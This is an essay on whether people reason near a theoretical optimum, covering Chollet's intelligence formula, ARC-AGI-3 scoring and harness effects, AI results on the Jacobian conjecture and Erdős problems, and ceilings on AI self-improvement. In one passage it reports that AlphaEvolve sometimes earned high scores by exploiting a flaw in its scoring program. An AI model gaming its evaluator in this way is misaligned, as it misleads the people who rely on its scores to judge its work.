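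Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that one can construct a problem such that, for any program that solves it, there is another that solves it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The faster program might need only the logarithm of the number of steps, so that 2^1000 steps become 1,000. This applies to the faster program too, so there is always a faster one. Hutter's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it compares his method only with programs that have the required proofs.

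Blum's problems are artificial, but matrix multiplication has a similar property. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1982 that for every method in a broad family of fast ones, there is another whose number of operations grows more slowly as the matrices get larger. Blum's theorem is still a weak objection to Chollet, because people only ever deal with a finite number of inputs, and on any finite list some program is the fastest.

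### Optimal for which problems?

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, limit the sense in which any learner can be best. Suppose a lamp is controlled by three switches, which have eight possible settings. There are 256 possible rules for which settings turn the lamp on. After someone has seen the lamp at seven settings, two rules still fit, one with the lamp on at the eighth setting and one with it off. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every way of guessing the eighth is right half the time.

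Real lamps don't work like this, and a learner who expects simple rules will do better with them. The theorems show that an optimum is always relative to a particular range of problems, some more likely than others. Chollet accepts this, since his 2019 measure depends on a scope of tasks and the value placed on each. But Towell could still be right that people are near the optimum only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced.

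One could try to cover all problems by giving more weight to simple ones. The theoretical design AIXI does this with every computable model of its surroundings, and some researchers took it to be an upper limit on intelligence. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, explains why the choice of universal machine undermines that claim. If AIXI only had to predict, changing the machine would add a limited number of errors. But AIXI also acts, and its starting assumptions affect which actions it tries. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unfortunate choice of machine, AIXI predicts disaster from any departure from a fixed routine. It therefore never departs from the routine and never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction.

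Bennett argues that a learner should instead choose the rule that fits the examples and excludes the fewest possibilities, even if it isn't the shortest. He argues that no other way of choosing generalises from fewer examples. The result assumes a fixed vocabulary for stating rules and treats all tasks in that vocabulary as equally likely, so it still depends on a language and a range of problems. Bennett also notes that extra intelligence isn't always useful, because a better way of choosing among the correct rules brings no gain when they all exclude equally many possibilities.

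### Chollet's formula

Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a learner acquires skills. In simplified form, intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks of

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what the learner knows about the task at the start, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is high when what works in training differs greatly from what the final test requires. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program that performs well enough on the task.

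Suppose that program has 1,000 bits and two learners each start with 600 of them, so their priors are 0.6. The first learner absorbs the missing 400 bits the first time she sees them, so her experience is 0.4. The second needs to see them three times. Chollet counts information as new until the learner has absorbed it, so the second learner's experience is 1.2. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 1.0 for the first learner and 1.8 for the second. If they end up equally skilled, the first scores 1.8 times as high.

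The definition thus offers one way to understand Chollet's "optimality bound", since nobody can do better than absorb every useful bit at once. But nobody can calculate how close a person comes to this bound, because priors and experience are each the difference between two uncomputable quantities. Upper limits on those quantities don't give even an upper limit on their difference.

The formula also leaves out computation. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but bases the definition on information alone. The rules of chess determine perfect play, and a short program could find it by searching every line, given enough time. A player who knows the rules therefore gains almost no information, in Chollet's sense, from years of practice. Most of what separates a beginner from a grandmaster is the search that remains after learning the rules, and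 the formula doesn't measure that search.

### Counting what a learner already knows

Even a rough count of priors and experience is hard to make. Chollet draws on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. He argues that evolution can't have added much knowledge specific to humans. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it could hold at most 750 megabytes, but nobody knows how much of that is relevant to a given puzzle.

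Whether a person or a language model has had more experience depends on what one counts. By one estimate, an eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so a 30-year-old who has been awake for about 175,000 hours has received around 6 × 10¹⁵ bits through one eye. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ bits of text, which is less than a tenth as much. But if the person hears or reads 30,000 words a day, the models have had tens of thousands of times as many words as she has. Chollet's definition would count only experience that was relevant and new, and nobody has that figure for either the person or the models.

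Chollet's practical solution was a test that needs only Core Knowledge. In the first version of ARC, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. He wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test to compare systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models trained on much of the internet almost certainly have such priors.

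*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The foundation gave the model ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, with numbers in place of colours. The instructions didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It also thinks that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models need little adaptation to solve new ones. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). These scores measure skill but not how much of it came from earlier practice.

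### Counting moves

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the foundation keeps half of the private games for testing commercial models.

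The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If that person needed h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

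(h / a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The report's text limits the score for a level to 115 percent, although its printed formula would allow 132. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100 percent.

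An ordinary person would score below 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, because people who failed a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had expressed the hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. Counting actions avoids the uncomputable quantities in Chollet's formula and penalises a system that tries everything. But it doesn't account for priors. For example, the foundation itself released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model. The small model's action count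 doesn't include whatever experience the stronger model needed to write those notes.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game affect the score, however much computation goes into choosing them. A player who works out the consequences of a move in advance needs fewer experiments, so more computation can look like more efficient learning.

### One model, two scores

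When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. Astra's best scores came at different reasoning settings, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that the settings don't explain the gap, since Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".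 TNW also corrects a popular comparison, which its own coverage had repeated, between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but independent researchers found an even larger effect. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, improved Sol's harness one step at a time:

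| Change, added to those above it | Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with the grid as numbers | 13.33 |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Written notes and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Access to every earlier image | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

The same trained model thus scored anywhere from 13 to 99. We can't say how much each feature contributes on its own, because its effect depends on which others are present. Images added 34 points to the official harness, but when Han and colleagues replaced them with numbers in the finished harness, the model did about as well as before.

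The foundation has good reasons to keep a standard harness. Its researchers found that a harness designed around a few known games could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but leave it at 0 on another. The score then partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

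Conditions that allow a fair comparison between models may still not allow one with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. Under the Standard harness, a model has notes but can't remember its earlier thinking. The adapter is closer to the testers' situation in this respect, though a model can keep far more of a game's history in view than the few chunks a person can hold in working memory.

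If a reasoner includes its tools, Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the adapter are two reasoners that share a trained network. Neither score measures the efficiency of Astra alone, just as how fast a Roman clerk could multiply depended on whether he had a counting board. This complicates Chollet's argument, which treats a mind's efficiency and the help it gets from tools as separate quantities. Researchers can compare reasoners that have the same tools, but the ranking may change with different tools.

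Later results add little, because the adapter score left almost no room for improvement. In October, Han and colleagues reported a score of 100 with Claude Opus 5, but this was on the public games, which the foundation considers easier and doesn't accept as a measure of progress. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but the results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) concern professional work such as spreadsheets and legal documents.

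### Are people close to the optimum?

No measure can support Chollet's claim in general, and none clearly refutes it. But in a few narrow tasks, researchers can calculate an optimum and compare people with it. In the board game Mastermind, a player has to find a hidden code of four pegs in six colours, and learns after each guess how many pegs are right. There are 1,296 possible codes. Kenji Koyama and Tony Lai calculated in 1993 that the best strategy needs 4.34 guesses on average, so someone who averages 5.2 uses about 20 percent more guesses than the minimum. The optimum can be calculated because the rules define every possible code and the codes are equally likely.

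People sometimes come close to such an optimum. In a study published in 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as a man's lifespan, given his current age, or a film's total earnings, given its takings so far. The median answers were usually close to the best possible predictions, which the researchers calculated from real statistics. This is modest support for Chollet, since a median hides individual errors and the subjects didn't have to form a new concept.

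Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to form new concepts, but nobody knows how few actions an ideal first-time player would need. The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game. A first-time player also has to explore, and the best way to explore depends on which games are likely. Suppose one of four buttons opens a door. Someone who knows the right button presses once. If all four are equally likely, a newcomer needs 2.5 presses on average, however clever she is. But if designers usually choose the button on the left, a newcomer who expects this will need fewer presses on average.

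Astra's results are the closest thing to evidence against Chollet. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Its advantage in learning may be greater than that figure, because even a player who understands a level must take some actions to finish it. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who understands it, 60 for the baseline player and 29 for the AI. The AI uses about half as many actions as the baseline player in total, but less than a quarter as many to learn the game (9 instead of 40).

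Astra was more efficient than people in actions, which would show that typical people are well short of the optimum if it had started with the same priors as the testers and used the same amount of computation. But nobody has measured its priors, and its computation was expensive. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize observes that once leading AI systems understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people. That fits the sceptical view that little advantage remains after a reasoner has the right abstraction, though the designers deliberately made games that people could finish within about 20 minutes.

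The human baseline also reflects middling performance by members of the public, and Chollet grants that individuals fall somewhat short of the optimum. The foundation has recorded the fewest actions any tester needed to complete each level on a first attempt. If an AI system with known training beat those records by a wide margin on unfamiliar games, using no more computation than a person, it would be hard to argue that even the best human learners are near the limit.

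## What do AI results in mathematics show?

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which ordinary people can finish, open problems in mathematics can show how a stronger reasoner would do on problems that have defeated experts. Mathematicians publish their concepts, so people and AI systems start with the same abstractions, and anyone with the training can check an answer. Capable people have worked on the famous problems for decades, which gives a rough idea of what human effort can achieve. Chance and missing data, which limit forecasters, hardly matter in mathematics.

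An AI system might solve an open problem by combining known methods in a new way, by finding a *construction* (a specific object with the required properties, such as a formula or an arrangement of points), or by inventing a new concept. Combinations and constructions would show how much a reasoner gains from speed, memory and search skill when it uses abstractions people already have. A new concept would be evidence about inventing abstractions, which Chollet expects AI to do little better than people.

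Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them didn't guarantee that AI could solve open ones.

### AlphaEvolve

Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a program that attempts a problem and another that scores the attempt. Language models propose changes to the first program, and the system runs and scores each new version. The highest-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes.

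AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method takes only 46, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a. That fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so the method does not work on blocks of a larger matrix.

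At each level, the new scheme uses 48 multiplications for every 49 in the old one. A matrix with about a million rows has ten levels, so the total number of multiplications falls by about 19 percent. With the same number of multiplications as before, someone could handle a matrix about 8 percent wider, which is a small gain on a problem where no one had made progress for 56 years.

AlphaEvolve also relied on an abstraction supplied by people. Researchers already knew that matrix multiplication can be represented as a three-dimensional table of numbers, and that a scheme with 48 multiplications corresponds to a split of this table into 48 simple pieces. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for such splits. About a month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that doesn't need complex numbers.

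DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, November 2025) describes a larger test on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. It sometimes obtained a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and it didn't disprove any major conjecture.

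A program found these constructions by searching, on problems where people had decided what to search for and how to score it. The results fit the sceptic's view fairly well, because people had already found answers as good, or nearly as good, as a much faster searcher could find, and most improvements were modest. But the study tested only one kind of search, and a far more surprising construction appeared the following summer.

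### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard University and the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in its current form in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

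The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another point using formulas built from addition and multiplication. Some maps are reversible close to every point and yet send distant points to the same place. Projecting a spiral car-park ramp straight down onto the ground does this, because each small patch of ramp lands on its own patch of ground, but several levels land on the same spot. A map is reversible close to a point if a quantity called the *Jacobian determinant* is nonzero there. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it completely, so no two points are sent to the same place.

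Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The map has no inverse because it sends different points to the same place.

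The result is not in doubt. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, and others did so in Lean. The conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension from three up and remains open in dimension two.

It is much less clear how Alpöge and the model found the map, because he hasn't published an account of the search. That makes it hard to say how much the model contributed, or how much computation it used.

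### Was it brute force?

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called the conjecture probably the biggest so far in which AI had played a significant role. But The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", since there are a great many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can.

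Terence Tao concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that brute force was highly unlikely to find Alpöge's map. The map has degree seven, meaning that no term multiplies more than seven variables together, counting repeats. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 360. Its Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, and about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. There are therefore far more conditions to meet than coefficients to adjust. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

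A search could still succeed quickly if it looked in the right small family of maps. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found such a family afterwards. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, starts from the fact that no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore fixes one coordinate as

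x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z),

which is such a product. If he can find two more coordinates that make the determinant a nonzero constant, the map must be a counterexample.

He assumes that z appears in the other two coordinates only to the first power. The determinant then contains no power of z higher than z², so he needs the coefficients of z² and z to be zero and the rest to be constant. Setting the z² coefficient to zero suggests a form for the terms that contain z. At each later stage he tries the simplest form that could work, until only six numbers remain unknown. The equations determine all six, the determinant is −1/9, and the map is Alpöge's in slightly different coordinates.

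With this family, someone needs to find only six numbers instead of 360, and a computer algebra program could do that in moments. The right abstraction leaves very little work, as it does for the mutilated chessboard. But van den Essen had seen the answer, and he chose his starting point after a former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed out that the last coordinate of Alpöge's map is a product. He had at first thought a counterexample this simple was too much to hope for.

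### The idea behind the map

Tao gives a geometric reason why such a map can exist. The polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic.

Now suppose the linear and quadratic factors share no root. If someone knows which root belongs to the linear factor and changes the cubic slightly, the roots move only slightly, so she can still identify that root. Like the ramp, multiplication is therefore reversible near every such pair of factors, but not as a whole.

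This isn't yet a counterexample, because the conjecture is about maps between spaces of the same dimension, and a linear and a quadratic factor together have five coefficients. Tao fixes the relative scale of the factors and one coefficient of their product. The pairs that satisfy both conditions form a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. Surprisingly, polynomial changes of coordinates turn this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. In What's new, Tao verifies this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

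In this case people understood the result within days, partly by using AI themselves, although Fortune (2026) described AI models as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found with AI, one day after the announcement. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm some of his calculations.

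The ingredients were familiar. Mathematicians have factored cubic polynomials for centuries, and in 1999 Anatoli Vitushkin had published a similar map built from quadratics, which wasn't a counterexample because its formulas involved division. The model may also have had a closer source. In an AI-generated paper on the counterexample, Adrian Vasiu recognised notation and ideas from a draft he had written with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, and he suggested that AI models had trained on the draft. Alpöge later said the three should receive credit to the extent that their work came close to the result.

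The counterexample is therefore best described as a construction from known concepts. It is weak evidence that machines can invent abstractions, but fairly strong evidence that people had not found everything their existing abstractions could produce, since a solution short enough for a social media post went unfound for 87 years. A sceptic can answer that much of the human effort went into the two-dimensional case, and that several experts had suspected the conjecture might fail in higher dimensions without finding a counterexample. On that view, the model's advantage was partly that Alpöge could have it try an approach that was unlikely to succeed, with little effort of his own. That is still an advantage over people, who have limited time for such attempts.

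Blumberg's remark that the counterexample taught mathematicians essentially nothing looks too harsh given the work that followed. A day after the announcement, Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples, and David Speyer soon explained the construction using the tangent lines of a plane curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs maps in every dimension above two that send arbitrarily many points to a typical target. Gao credits himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and the writing. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) uses a modified version of Alpöge's map to disprove a related conjecture about differential equations.

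Mathew's complaint is more persuasive. He told Fortune that people can check that the map is correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The announcement didn't include one, and other people had to supply it.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

A single success doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Noahpinion calls solving Erdős problems "almost child's play" for the best models. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. Some turned out to be easy, while others remain unsolved despite decades of work. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Erdős problems have become an informal central benchmark for AI mathematics.

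*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, made the test more rigorous. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, chose the hardest and most interesting of 652 open problems. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Three of the set's 68 conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so each candidate became a conjecture.

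A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, whose checker accepts only complete proofs. For each one, it gets a single attempt of up to 72 hours and $300, with algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

By this standard, Erdős problems are far from easy. But the test may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Some arguments also rely on published theorems that Lean's library lacks, so the model has to prove those too. Astra had two successes and the others had none, which is too small a difference to rank Astra above them with any confidence.

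Many more of the conjectures were solved soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from Epoch's official runs, from its extra attempts with larger budgets or different software, and from anyone else, with or without AI. All 17 solutions appeared within about three months, though most of the problems had received a great deal of attention over several decades.

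### OpenAI's manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, and many include proofs in Lean. For the Erdős problems on Epoch's list, other people can run the Lean proofs through a checker. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so those results are weaker evidence until specialists have read them.

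OpenAI used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. That claim deserves weight only to the extent that mathematicians outside the company confirm the argument. A correct proof about one of the Erdős problems raises confidence in the model, but it doesn't show that a long argument in another field is correct.

Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgment either. In August OpenAI had announced ten results by Astra, also with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and that none of the ten had yet been peer reviewed. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI search on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers. The system disproved the statement under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version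 remains open. In Epoch's test, Bloom dealt with this problem beforehand by choosing or reviewing the formal statements himself.

The reason for such care is an episode from October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. People had already solved the problems, but finding their solutions was useful, and it supports the earlier point that a reasoner can gain from published abstractions just by recognising where they apply.

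### Unreported failures

OpenAI's August announcement listed ten successes but not the number of attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. Ten successes would be a success rate of 50 percent in 20 attempts but 1 percent in 1,000. Either rate would be remarkable for problems this difficult, but the higher one would give much more reason to expect the model to solve the next problem.

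In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao named this reporting bias as one of four weaknesses in the evidence. He also said that companies seldom disclose the cost of the attempts or how much mathematicians guided the model, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems.

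Results are available for every attempt in several tests. One earlier project ran a proof-search system on every Erdős statement then in a public library of formal conjectures. Another, First Proof, used problems that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, 30 expert referees graded the work of four AI systems without knowing its source.

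| Test | Problems attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 7 received at least one passing grade |
| Search of formal Erdős statements | 353 open statements | 9 settled |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 open conjectures chosen for difficulty | 2 settled |

The tests used different systems and rules, so one can't read the rows as a steady decline with difficulty. But the first row differs from the others as one would expect if models do well on problems that a short argument can settle and much less often solve problems that have defeated experts. The count of nine settled statements overstates the second result, because the statements belong to only seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

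The selection of problems affects credit for results as well as success rates. One of Astra's ten results was that some groups are not *sofic*. A group describes a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes a report that two publicly available models then proved the same result in ordinary chats. Mowshowitz infers that the barrier is often just asking the right question.

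He may be right, but the later users, unlike the first, knew that the problem could be solved. Knowing this helps people decide where to spend their effort, even without a hint about the method. It would be fairer to give older models a large set of unsolved problems, as Epoch does.

If asking is the main barrier, people with AI tools can get much of the gain. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives the example of Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who produced a proof of Erdős problem 1196 with a language model's help. Chollet could count Price as a person with an external tool, but this tool contributed far more of the mathematics than a notebook or a calculator would have.

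### When is a concept new?

Most of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on provide little evidence about new concepts. Bloom describes many of them as obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular, and says their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A search through known methods can solve such problems without any deep idea, so they mainly show what inexpensive, persistent work can achieve.

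Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, each the subject of many papers. One is the *unit distance problem*, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Bloom calls the solutions to the three problems a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

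It is hard to separate new concepts from new uses of old ones. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Because the branch already existed, the solution looks like a new combination of known methods. But recognizing that a theory applies to a distant problem can be as valuable as inventing a theory, and mathematicians often admire each other for making such connections.

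Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. They therefore don't claim that a solution to one of their problems must contain a new idea, though Bloom thinks it probably would.

An AI result may be new even if it looks routine once somebody has explained it. Van den Essen's derivation makes the Jacobian counterexample look almost routine, but the colouring of the chessboard also looks routine to anyone who has seen it. If looking routine in hindsight made a result a recombination, few human discoveries would count as new. The solution to a famous problem is not necessarily conceptually deep, either. How long a problem stays unsolved depends on how many people tried and what they tried, as well as on how good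 an idea the solution needs.

No general measure of a concept's value exists, so the best available sign is probably whether the concept solves problems other than the one it was made for. Epoch's collection of problems offers such a test. Seven of them concern *Sidon sets*, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 5, 11} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3, 4} doesn't, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Bloom thinks it's possible, though it would be very surprising, that one new insight could settle all seven. If a model found one, the result would be hard to attribute to a lucky search. Seven unrelated tricks would be impressive in a different way, and closer to what the sceptic expects.

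The results so far suggest that stronger reasoners gain more from known abstractions than the four-step argument allows. The unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture weren't routine, since people had failed to solve them, but they weren't hard for everyone either, since stronger reasoners solved them without impossible amounts of computation. However, three-quarters of the conjectures in Epoch's set were still open at the end of October, and nobody knows how many of those have short solutions.

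### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a model can test a finished proof automatically. Much other research lacks both a fixed question and a clear test for the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

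Two cases can't establish a general limit. The original authors understood the questions well, but they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Human work often fails too, since NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions. Even so, the contrast with mathematics is plausible. The agents could evidently write and run experiments. But they also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and how much the results proved, and no program could check those decisions.

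This fits the argument that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear. If a model writes a thousand faulty proofs and one correct one, Lean can identify the correct one with almost no effort, but finding one good research paper among a thousand weak ones requires somebody to read them all.

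## What follows for forecasts of AI progress?

Even if AI could do only slightly better than people on any given problem, it could still have large effects. Suppose doctors classify 92 percent of a type of scan correctly, and the information in the scans allows at most 95 percent. Then no AI system can beat these doctors by more than three percentage points. But a system that reads scans for a few pence each could serve towns that have no specialist, and patients there would gain far more. A limit on the gain per problem does not determine how many problems AI systems will solve, how quickly, or at what cost.

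The bound counts against what Reed calls the default story, in which superintelligence arrives shortly after companies automate AI research. If designing AI is a problem on which better reasoning helps only a little, each generation will be slightly better than the last at designing its successor. Each generation could still be faster, cheaper and more numerous, so a forecaster needs to know which of these improvements has a limit.

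### Kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists six ceilings that AI systems might reach while improving themselves. The last column of the table adds what could raise each one.

| What sets the ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict every chaotic system | Nothing |
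| Physical resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow | More matter and energy |
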